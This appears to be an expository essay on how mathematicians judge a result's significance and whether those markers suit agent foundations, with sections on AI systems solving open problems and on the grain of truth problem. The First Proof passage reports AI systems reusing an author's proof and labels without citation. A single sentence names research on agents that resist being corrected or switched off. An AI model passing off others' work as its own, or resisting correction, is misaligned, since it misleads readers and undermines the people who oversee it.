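# How pure mathematics and theoretical computer science recognize significant results, and whether their markers work for agent foundations

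## What significance means in theory, and what agent foundations studies

Pure mathematics uses proof to study abstract structures such as numbers, shapes and sets. Theoretical computer science uses proof to study computation, including which problems a machine can solve and how much time and memory it needs. Researchers in both fields prove far more theorems than any one person can read, so they have to judge which ones matter. Significance is how much a result matters to its field. Mathematicians have no formula for it and rely on markers, which are observable signs that experts take as evidence of significance. One marker is that a result answers a question others had tried and failed to answer.

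Agent foundations is much smaller and younger than pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. Its researchers study idealized agents, which are mathematical models of things that hold beliefs and choose actions in pursuit of goals. Most of them hope this work will help make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They prove theorems as mathematicians do, but they have very few colleagues to judge the results. To tell whether mathematicians' markers of significance work in this field, we first need to know what the markers are supposed to detect, and mathematicians themselves often don't distinguish significance from other virtues.

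### Correctness, difficulty, depth and beauty

Most correct theorems are of no interest to anyone. Multiplying two very large numbers for the first time establishes a new truth, but nobody will publish it. Papers with mistakes in them, however, can matter a good deal. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved in 2004 that the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced runs such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Tao recounts in *What is Good Mathematics?* that they needed a construction Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had devised for a paper on gaps between primes. Goldston and Yıldırım retracted that paper because of an unrelated error, and later repaired it with new ideas from János Pintz. The part that Green and Tao borrowed was sound, so a paper can be useful to others even if its main argument fails.

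Difficulty is also distinct from significance. Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any such list, one can write down a new sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. This sequence is missing from the list, so some infinities are larger than others. The argument takes a few lines and changed mathematics. Cheng and McLarty (2026), in *On the Depth of Wiles's Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, contrast it with Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours suffice for any map, an exhaustive check of cases that they call "technically massive yet conceptually shallow". They do credit Cantor with overcoming a different difficulty, that of having the idea at all, so the two examples show only that importance is distinct from the amount of labour a proof takes.

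Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer example. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It went unproved for 358 years, yet hardly anything follows from it. Andrew Wiles proved it by establishing a large part of a different conjecture, which matches certain cubic curves (elliptic curves) with highly symmetric functions (modular forms) and has many consequences. Newspapers celebrated the proof of Fermat's theorem, but number theorists prize Wiles's work mainly for its progress on the other conjecture and for its methods.

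Depth is harder to pin down, and roughly means how far below the surface of a subject a result lies. The number theorist G. H. Hardy called the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, deep because its proof needed powerful methods from the theory of functions. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later found a proof that did not need those methods. In *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, the logician Martin Davis (2015) thought one could only speculate whether this would have changed Hardy's mind. If it had, the theorem would have become less deep but no less important to number theory. Hardy also thought that Euclid's theorem, that there are infinitely many primes, was very important but not very deep, since its proof uses nothing beyond divisibility.

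Hardy used chess problems as an example of beauty without significance. He regarded them as genuine mathematics, and a fine one can give a good deal of aesthetic pleasure. But their ideas connect with little outside the game, and Hardy thought people would reason just as they do now if nobody had invented chess.

### Hardy's seriousness, and a puzzle about reversed numbers

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1992, first published in 1940), Hardy says that chess problems lack "seriousness". He considers a theorem serious if it contains significant ideas, and an idea significant if it connects in a natural and illuminating way with a large complex of other mathematical ideas. A theorem's seriousness therefore depends on how its ideas connect to the rest of mathematics, not on its practical uses.

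Hardy thought a significant idea needed both depth and generality, though he warned that neither is easy to define. He used generality in three senses. The idea should be part of many mathematical constructs and be used in proofs of many different kinds, the theorem should extend considerably and be typical of a whole class, and the proof should connect many different ideas. His model was the ancient proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Much the same argument covers the square roots of 3, 5 and 7, and with a little more work, every root of a whole number that is not itself a whole number.

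Hardy's example of a theorem that fails the test comes from a book of mathematical recreations. The only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals are 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089. He considered this an odd fact, suitable for puzzle columns, with a tiresome proof and no capacity for "any significant generalization".

Mathematicians have since written more than a dozen papers generalizing it. For example, inserting 9s in the middle of 2178 gives more numbers that reverse when multiplied by 4. When 2178 is multiplied by 4, the 8 gives 32, which carries 3, and the 7 gives 28 + 3 = 31, which also carries 3. A 9 inserted after the 1 gives 36 + 3 = 39, which leaves a 9 and carries 3 again, so the other digits of the product don't change. So 4 × 21978 = 87912, 4 × 219978 = 879912, and so on. Alan Sutcliffe extended the question to other number bases in 1966 and showed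 that a base g above 3 has a two-digit example exactly when g + 1 is not prime. Anne Ludington Young represented the possible carries as tree diagrams in 1992. Neil Sloane, who founded the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, condensed her trees into finite graphs in 2014 and used them to count the examples in base 10. The count for t digits is twice a Fibonacci number (two each for four, five, six and seven digits, four for eight digits, and so on).

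Sloane concluded that Hardy had been wrong, and several others who worked on the problem agreed. Whether Hardy was wrong depends on what "significant" means. If it only means non-trivial, the later papers refute him. He was also wrong that nothing in the example appeals much to a mathematician, since it plainly appealed to Sloane. But Hardy was asking whether the idea enters into proofs of many different kinds. Nobody seems to have used Sloane's graphs to prove anything except facts about reversed numbers, whereas irrational numbers turn up all over mathematics. The two theorems differ much less in the other two senses of generality, because the reversal theorem extends about as readily as the theorem about the square root of 2. A result can therefore collect follow-up papers for half a century without becoming any less isolated, so the number of those papers is an unreliable measure of significance.

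### Tao's list

Hardy tried to find the one quality that separates the best mathematics from the rest. Tao instead listed every kind of good mathematics he could think of. His list has 21 entries and ends with "etc., etc." Twelve are kinds of activity: problem-solving, technique, theory, insight, discovery, application, exposition, pedagogy, vision, taste, public relations, and work on the foundations or history of the subject. The other nine are qualities of the work: rigorous, beautiful, elegant, creative, useful, strong, deep, intuitive, and definitive. He stresses that rigour is only one component of good mathematics.

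Tao denies that the list has a single correct ranking. He calls mathematical quality "high-dimensional" and says it has no obvious canonical total ordering, which would place any two items above, below or level with each other. For example, a survey article that opens up a subject for beginners and a sharp bound that settles a technical question are both good, but no agreed scale compares them. Tao says mathematicians weigh the qualities differently because a field may need different things at different stages, schools attract people with similar tastes, and mathematicians have different talents. He still wants each field to keep a rough, changing consensus about what it needs most, partly because a field that pursues only one or two of the qualities can stagnate.

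Tao also tentatively conjectures that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce good mathematics of other kinds, so there may be a universal notion of quality. This is in tension with his list. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every length. Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it in 1936, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975. Hillel Furstenberg then proved it in a very different way, using dynamical systems, and others found two more proofs. Green and Tao's theorem about the primes came out of the effort to combine these approaches. But Tao picked this example because it went well. One would also have to look at admired results that led nowhere to know whether good work usually leads to more good work.

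A marker may support the claim that a result matters, but if Tao is right, no set of markers can be combined into a score for comparing a new theory with a clever proof.

The logician Harvey Friedman (2014) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Math Depth/Maddy*, that he had never heard mathematicians discuss what good mathematics is in general, though they do discuss the merits of particular developments in particular areas.

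### What philosophers have made of depth

Philosophers have tried to give a general account of significance, but they have mostly studied depth, because mathematicians use the word freely. Andrew Arana found it in more than a hundred articles published in a single leading journal since the 1920s. In *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* (2014), Arana distinguished four views of what depth means and asked whether each yields a notion that is reasonably precise, stable over time, and independent of our passing interests and human limitations.

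On the genetic view, a theorem is deep if sufficiently talented mathematicians proved it. Two mathematicians argued for the depth of Szemerédi's theorem in this way, by counting the Fields Medallists who had contributed to it. Arana objects that talent may be a matter of reputation, and that the view would count even great mathematicians' minor theorems as deep.

On the evidentialist view, a theorem's depth depends on some quality of its proof. The number theorist Daniel Shanks thought of a deep theorem as one whose proof takes a great deal of work, because it is long, complicated or difficult, or because it involves branches of mathematics that do not appear relevant. Szemerédi's proof fits this description, since he had to print a flow chart to guide readers through it. Arana objects that a proof can use tools from a seemingly unrelated branch without taking much work. As an undergraduate,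 Furstenberg used topology, the study of continuity and shape, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and his proof is short and easy to follow. A theorem may also have several proofs, and someone could later find an easy one.

Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, summarizes Arana's other two views. The consequentialist view measures a theorem's depth by some quality of its consequences or of its proofs' consequences, and the cosmological view measures it by the order and unexpected structure that the theorem reveals. Consequences are more tangible, but they take time to appear. Évariste Galois's contemporaries largely ignored his work on what became group theory, so by the consequentialist measure it would not have counted as deep until after his death. Arana thinks all four accounts have serious problems because each is too vague, too subjective, or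 leaves out theorems that are obviously deep.

Arana's paper came out of an April 2014 workshop at the University of California, Irvine. *Philosophia Mathematica* gathered the workshop's papers into a special issue on mathematical depth (McNulty 2015). In an afterword, the editors listed five candidate criteria for depth. A deep result may connect apparently disparate fields, use tools from outside its own subject, find order in chaos, organize or explain a body of material, or transform a field or open a new one. Every deep theorem the editors knew of met at least one of these criteria, but this is a weak test because the criteria are loose enough for shallow theorems to meet them too. For example, Hardy thought Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes was not very deep, but it meets the criterion about outside tools because Furstenberg gave a topological proof of it.

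Cheng and McLarty conclude that depth has no definition. They compare it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's treatment of games. Chess, football and patience share no single feature that makes them games, but they overlap in enough ways to form a family. Cheng and McLarty separate the depth of proofs from the depth of theorems. For proofs, the overlapping features are difficulty, originality, fruitfulness, unity and explanatory power, none of which is strictly necessary or enough alone. They argue that these features strengthen one another in Wiles's proof. Because the proof unites elliptic curves with modular forms, it explains why Fermat's equation has no solutions. A solution would produce an elliptic curve that matches no modular form, and Wiles showed that no such curve exists.

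The family-resemblance view fits the evidence better than any single-criterion account, though Cheng and McLarty are somewhat inconsistent about it. They allow that a proof strong in originality and fruitfulness may be deep even if it is only moderate in other respects, but conclude that brilliance in one or two respects is not enough. They also drew their criteria partly from Wiles's case and then applied them to it, so that test cannot show how well the criteria would sort proofs whose standing is in doubt.

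### Markers as evidence

If even depth resists definition, significance is unlikely to do better, and working mathematicians have to go by signs. Five recur in what they say about one another's work:

- A result solves an open problem when it answers a precisely stated question that a community knew of and nobody had yet answered.
- It unifies when it shows that several separate results are instances of one theory or principle.
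- A connection carries problems or methods between two fields that remain distinct.
- Fruitfulness is a result's power to generate further questions, results and methods.
- Reuse happens when people other than the authors take up a result or method to do something else with it.

Hardy wrote that a theorem's consequences are merely the evidence for its seriousness. On this view, Galois's ideas were significant from the beginning, and their later uses only let other people see it. A consequentialist would say that the uses made them significant. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone judging a recent result, because most of its uses lie in the future either way.

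A sign is evidence for a property when it is more common where the property is present than where it is absent. The larger the ratio between those two frequencies, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the results in a field are significant, and that 60 per cent of the significant results solve an open problem but only 10 per cent of the others do. Out of a hundred results, six are significant and solve an open problem, and nine are insignificant and solve one. Solving an open problem therefore raises the chance that a result is significant from 10 per cent to 6 in 15, or 40 per cent, which is still less than even.

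A marker's ratio depends on the field. In a field where researchers mostly answer questions they posed themselves, insignificant results will solve "open problems" nearly as often as significant ones, and the marker will be almost no evidence of significance. One also can't simply multiply the strengths of several markers together if the same few friends posed the problem, admired the solution and reused it. A marker that works well in number theory could therefore be much weaker in a field with other habits or very few people.

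### Agent foundations

The usual mathematical model of a rational agent comes from decision theory. The agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action, and a number, called a utility, to how good that outcome would be. It then takes the action with the highest average utility. This model works well for a gambler at a table, but it assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, has unlimited time to think, and never has to reason about something as complicated as itself. Agent foundations studies rational belief and choice without these assumptions.

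One problem in agent foundations is how to be uncertain about mathematics. Under the ordinary rules of probability, every statement that follows from the axioms must have probability 1, so an ideal reasoner would already know every theorem and could never be 10 per cent confident that some far-off digit of pi is a 7. Real reasoners, human or machine, have that kind of uncertainty until they do the calculation. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another problem arises when two agents try to predict each other, because a complete model of one contains a model of the other, which contains a model of the first, without end. Reflective oracles, from 2015, are hypothetical devices that answer probabilistic questions about programs that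 can themselves consult the oracle. They make it possible to describe such agents without the regress. Other work in the field bears more obviously on safety, such as how to design an agent that pursues a goal but does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.

The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. In 2014 two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, wrote a technical agenda that later appeared as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which gave the field its name. They argued that nobody could be confident in the behaviour of a highly capable AI system without first understanding, at least in principle, what it would mean for such a system to reason and decide well. In 2018 Garrabrant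 and Abram Demski reframed many of the field's problems as problems of "embedded agency", the situation of an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, and small groups, some academics and independent researchers continue the work.

Probably a few dozen people work full time on agent foundations in 2026. The exact number is uncertain because the field has no register and overlaps with decision theory, logic and learning theory. Fewer still could referee any given theorem. Pure mathematics, by comparison, has tens of thousands of active researchers.

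People often ask at once whether results in agent foundations are good theory, as Cantor's argument is and the fact about 8712 is not, and whether they help make AI safe. A method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements could become a lasting part of logic without ever affecting the design of an AI system. Hardy, who thought the best mathematics almost wholly useless, would not have counted that against it. An engineer's simple check might make a system much safer and interest no theorist at all. Mathematicians developed their markers to judge theory. Those markers bear on safety only if the idealized agents in the theorems resemble the AI systems that companies build closely enough for someone to apply the theorems to them.

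## Solving a problem that others posed

Mathematicians give a solved open problem a lot of weight because whoever solves it did not choose the question. A researcher who invents a definition can adjust it until it yields good theorems, but nobody could adjust Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement had been fixed since 1637. An old problem also comes with a record of failed attempts, so its solution probably contains something that earlier researchers lacked. Other mathematicians can easily see that the new theorem answers the old question, even if only specialists can check the proof.

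DeDeo (2023), in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, argues that mathematicians learn what a theorem is worth by getting stuck. Someone who gets stuck trying to prove theorem B, and finds that theorem A removes the obstacle, knows from experience why A matters, and other people rely on that person's testimony. A scientist can often measure how much a factor matters by varying it, but mathematicians can't make a proved theorem false to see what would change, because the resulting mathematics would be inconsistent. If DeDeo is right, the many people who tried and failed to solve a problem also learned what its solution would be good for.

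### Hallett's criterion

The philosopher Michael Hallett turned this marker into a rule for judging whole theories. His *Towards a Theory of Mathematical Research Programmes* (1979) adapts Imre Lakatos's account of natural science, in which a theory earns credit by predicting facts that nobody used in constructing it. Hallett proposed that a mathematical theory earns credit by solving problems that its makers did not design it to solve. He took the idea from David Hilbert, who said in his 1925 lecture *On the Infinite* that the final test of a new theory is whether it answers older questions that it was not created to answer.

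The reasoning is like a statistician's objection to testing a model on the data that produced it. If competent people design a theory to answer a question, it will probably answer that question whether or not it has any other merit. It would be a strange coincidence if a theory with no other merit also settled something unrelated. For example, nineteenth-century algebraists who studied polynomial equations found that their methods also settled whether a ruler and compass can double the volume of a cube, which Greek geometers had asked two thousand years earlier. (They can't.)

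Hilbert wanted to test his own theory of proofs this way. He sketched how it would prove Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between the infinity of the whole numbers and that of the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The sketch didn't work. Kurt Gödel later showed that the standard axioms cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either.

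To apply the criterion, a judge has to know what a theory's makers had in mind, which can be hard to establish and easy to misremember. The criterion also gives no credit to a clever trick that solves a famous problem without any theory behind it. And a new theory may be able to solve an old problem that nobody has yet applied it to, so failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

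Carl Friedrich Gauss declined to work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1816. He wrote that it held little interest for him as an isolated statement, because he could easily state many like it that nobody could prove or refute. The problem was isolated, as he said, but attempts to solve it produced good mathematics. Ernst Kummer's work on it in the 1840s, for instance, helped to create algebraic number theory.

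Around 1955, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura proposed the conjecture that Wiles later used, which then had no known connection to Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that it matches some modular form. Cheng and McLarty trace how the two questions came together. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the cases where the exponent is 4 or an odd prime, and earlier mathematicians had proved it for 3 and 4. A counterexample would therefore give positive integers with aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. In the mid-1980s, Gerhard Frey used such a hypothetical solution to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which he suspected was too unusual to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre proved part of this, and Ken Ribet completed the argument in 1986 by showing that if the curve matched a modular form, it would also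 match a much simpler form of a kind that does not exist. After this, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Wiles needed the conjecture only for "semistable" curves, a class that includes Frey's. He worked with Galois representations, which record the symmetries of number systems as matrices. Every elliptic curve gives rise to such representations, one for each prime, and so do the relevant modular forms. Wiles compared two algebraic objects, R, which describes every suitable representation that extends a given simple one, and T, which describes only those that come from modular forms. T could have been smaller than R, and most of the work was in proving that they are the same. It follows that if the simple representation is modular, so is the curve it comes from.

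Wiles started from a result known since about 1980: the representation for the prime 3 is modular as long as it doesn't break into smaller pieces. When it does, he used the prime 5 instead. He announced the proof in 1993. A referee's questions exposed a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994.

By 2001 Taylor and three others had extended the result to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers. This also showed that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, makes sense for every such curve. Each elliptic curve has a function that encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime, and the conjecture concerns the behaviour of this function at a point where its defining formula breaks down. Before modularity was proved for all these curves, nobody could show in general that the function had a value at that point.

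This is a very strong case for Hallett's criterion, because Taniyama and Shimura were not thinking of Fermat, and thirty years passed before Frey saw a link. The comparison of R with T doesn't count in the same way, since Wiles developed it to prove Fermat's theorem. It gained its standing later, when others used it to prove theorems about other kinds of representation. Fermat's theorem served mostly as a target. A famous problem can show that a theory is powerful even if the answer has little use.

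### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. This is a reason not to rely too much on the idea that solutions to open problems are easy to check.

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof uses Kempe's strategy of assuming that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They used a computer to show that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that a map containing it could not be the smallest to need five colours. So no map needs five colours. The calculations took more than a thousand hours of computer time. In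 1997 four other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier later checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step.

Nobody now doubts the theorem, but the proof checks hundreds of cases and gives little idea of why the number is four. Appel and Haken's methods also do badly on Hallett's criterion, because the two men and their predecessors developed them for this problem, though graph theorists have since used one part, a way of proving that certain arrangements must occur, on other colouring questions. The long search for a proof was more productive than the proof itself. In 1912, for instance, George Birkhoff introduced a polynomial that counts the colourings of a map, hoping to settle the question with it, and mathematicians have studied it in its own right ever since. If someone had proved the theorem by brute calculation in 1853,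 much of graph theory might have developed much later.

### What AI systems have done to the marker

Until recently, a solved open problem meant that a person had spent months or years on it. Since 2025, AI systems have been solving open problems too, but the first widely publicized claim failed because the problems were not open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

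One way around this difficulty is to use questions whose answers the author has found but not shared. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten such questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question arose in one author's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians did not claim that the questions were significant. Most were lemmas taken from larger works, and many would not have been publishable alone. The mathematicians also stressed that they were testing only the last and best-specified stage of research. They point out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of making such objects change shape over time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has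 Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of the ten questions within the week allowed, with varying amounts of human help.

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that at least one of four systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems. One system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees. Three systems solved a discrete geometry problem by translating a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem, and several solutions reused his terminology, and even his labels, without citing him. On one metric geometry problem, no system made real progress. Answers to a third batch were released on 14 October 2026. According to the organizers' scores in *Continual Graph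 Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, and ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates calls to AI models, solved nine.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part 1/2. If true, the hypothesis would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the primes are spread. The manuscript contains a claimed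 proof that no zeros have real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that this would bring a human "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

The release also made it much harder to check whether a problem has been solved. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and only 127 come with a proof that a computer can verify (The Economist's account in The Week, *Mathspocalypse now*, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). One mathematician found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). *Calabi-Yau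 at 50* (He, 2026), written about a month after the release, says the general verdict ranges from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are simply wrong.

AI raises one of the invented figures, the share of insignificant results that solve an open problem. A model can try thousands of questions in the time a person needs for one, including questions that nobody cared enough about to work on. Solving an open problem is therefore weaker evidence of significance than it was in 2024, unless one knows something about the problem.

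### Hard, or merely neglected?

To judge such a result, one most needs to know why the problem was still open. It may have resisted strong mathematicians for decades, or it may have sat in an old paper that nobody read. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. They except three problems that were famous in their fields and had attracted many papers and partial results.

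One of the three is the unit distance problem. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using class field theory, a deep part of algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of geometry did not normally use. By Hallett's criterion, much of the credit goes to class field theory, which mathematicians developed for quite different purposes.

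To separate hard problems from neglected ones in advance, Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, choosing those whose solution, if a human had produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The research institute Epoch AI then gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A solution counted only if it passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. One of the five was a question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. He conjectured that if no two subsets of a set of n whole numbers have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8, then the largest number must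 be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

The other 63 problems remained unsolved, most of them after two to five attempts. This seems to support Bloom's judgement well, though a model may find an argument and still fail to write it out in Lean. The Lean version of the unit distance counterexample was 1.2 million lines long, compared with 18 pages in ordinary prose.

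Epoch AI also keeps a list of open problems from many sources, each with an answer that a computer program can check. Before anyone solves them, mathematicians grade how significant a solution would be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the grades, and He counts how many problems had fallen by autumn 2026:

| Grade | What it requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least ten years ago; at least two independent teams have worked on it; connected to wider questions | 6 of 22 |
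| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with this as typical output, but few outside the subfield would care | 2 of 18 |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | 1 of 6 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | 1 of 3 |

AI systems solved five of these ten alone, and humans working with AI solved the other five. The rates are 27, 11, 17 and 33 per cent. The numbers are too small to show much, but there is no sign that problems with higher grades are less likely to be solved.

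The requirement of two independent teams is meant to exclude neglected problems, but it has not always succeeded. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had settled a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. They had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts, and Brian expected a solution to be publishable. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem because it was not notable enough, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI may have been right, but people may also think less of a problem once a machine has solved it. Problems are graded in advance to keep the solution from affecting the grade, and Epoch AI made this judgment afterward.

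People can also work on a problem for years but neglect to try AI on it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, including the first example of a "non-sofic" group, a kind of algebraic object that finite permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had looked for one for about thirty years. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes observers who got two publicly available models to prove the same thing in an ordinary chat. He takes this as a sign that many proofs were within reach and nobody had asked for them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because knowing that a problem has a solution and which way the answer goes helps a great deal.

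Terence Tao complained in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Bloom's fixed list addresses that problem for one family of problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.

None of this shows whether a particular solution contains a new idea. Bloom, who also advises Epoch AI on its other list, recommends in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* reading the methods and asking whether they solve other problems or change how people understand an area. He adds that a solution's importance may take decades to become clear. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a fellow editor, thinks many of the problems can be judged only in retrospect, since a solution may have done something new or merely scaled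 up existing ideas. Both in effect advise relying on other markers once a problem is solved.

The experience of getting stuck is also disappearing. DeDeo predicted in 2023 that automation would remove it, leaving mathematicians with less to base their judgements of value on. The Week quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, who edits mathematics coverage at Quanta Magazine, making a similar point about the October release. She says mathematicians pose problems because they "represent interesting journeys", while AI models go straight to the end. The Week also reports that researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers because they fear bots will collect them. If that continues, fewer problems will be posed publicly.

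### The grain of truth problem

Agent foundations has few results that answer a question from outside the field. The best known comes from game theory and concerns players who learn about each other. Two people play the same game repeatedly, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be following, and updates it after every round. Each always chooses the action with the best expected long-run payoff.

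In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that these players eventually predict each other accurately if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Their play then gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a "grain of truth".

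This condition is much harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose each player has a prior over some set of strategies and plays a best response to it. That best response must also be in the set, or the opponent will have given it no probability. Small sets can have this property. The obvious large set, all computable strategies, does not, because no program can compute a best response to a mixture of all of them. In 1997 John Nachbar proved that, under fairly natural conditions, players in a wide range of repeated games cannot have priors that let them learn to predict each other and also have best responses within the set of strategies they can learn to predict. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a related impossibility result in 2001. The open problem was to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over itself.

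Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein (2016) gave their answer in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. A reflective oracle takes a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p and no if the probability is less than p, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

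Letting the oracle answer at random prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then output 1 only if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the program never outputs 1 after a yes and always does after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle can do this for all programs at once, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used to show that equilibria exist.

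The solution to the grain of truth problem then goes as follows.

1. Take the set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes every ordinary computable strategy, since a program need not consult the oracle.
2. From one player's point of view, the rest of the world consists of the game and the other players. If the game and their strategies all run on programs with the oracle, one can join these into a single program. The player's prior covers all such programs, so it gives the true one a positive probability.
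3. To predict what happens next, the player averages the predictions of all the programs, weighted by their current probabilities. A program with the oracle can calculate this average too, by asking about different values of p and closing in on the answer.
4. To choose between actions A and B, the player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half if A promises the higher payoff, below one half if B does, and exactly one half if they tie. The player then asks the oracle about this program with p set to one half. If A is better the oracle says yes, and if B is better it says no. If they tie it may say anything, which does no harm because both actions are best.

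An ordinary computer would fail at the last step. It can estimate two payoffs ever more precisely, but if they are equal, it may never determine that they are. With the oracle, the best response is itself a program in the set, as the problem required. Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to sets that meet further conditions.

A player whose prior contains the truth can still do badly if it doesn't know the game. It might wrongly believe that some action leads to disaster, never try it, and so never discover the mistake. Leike and his colleagues therefore considered players who explore by Thompson sampling. From time to time, such a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. They proved that the probability that each player is close to a best response then tends to 1.

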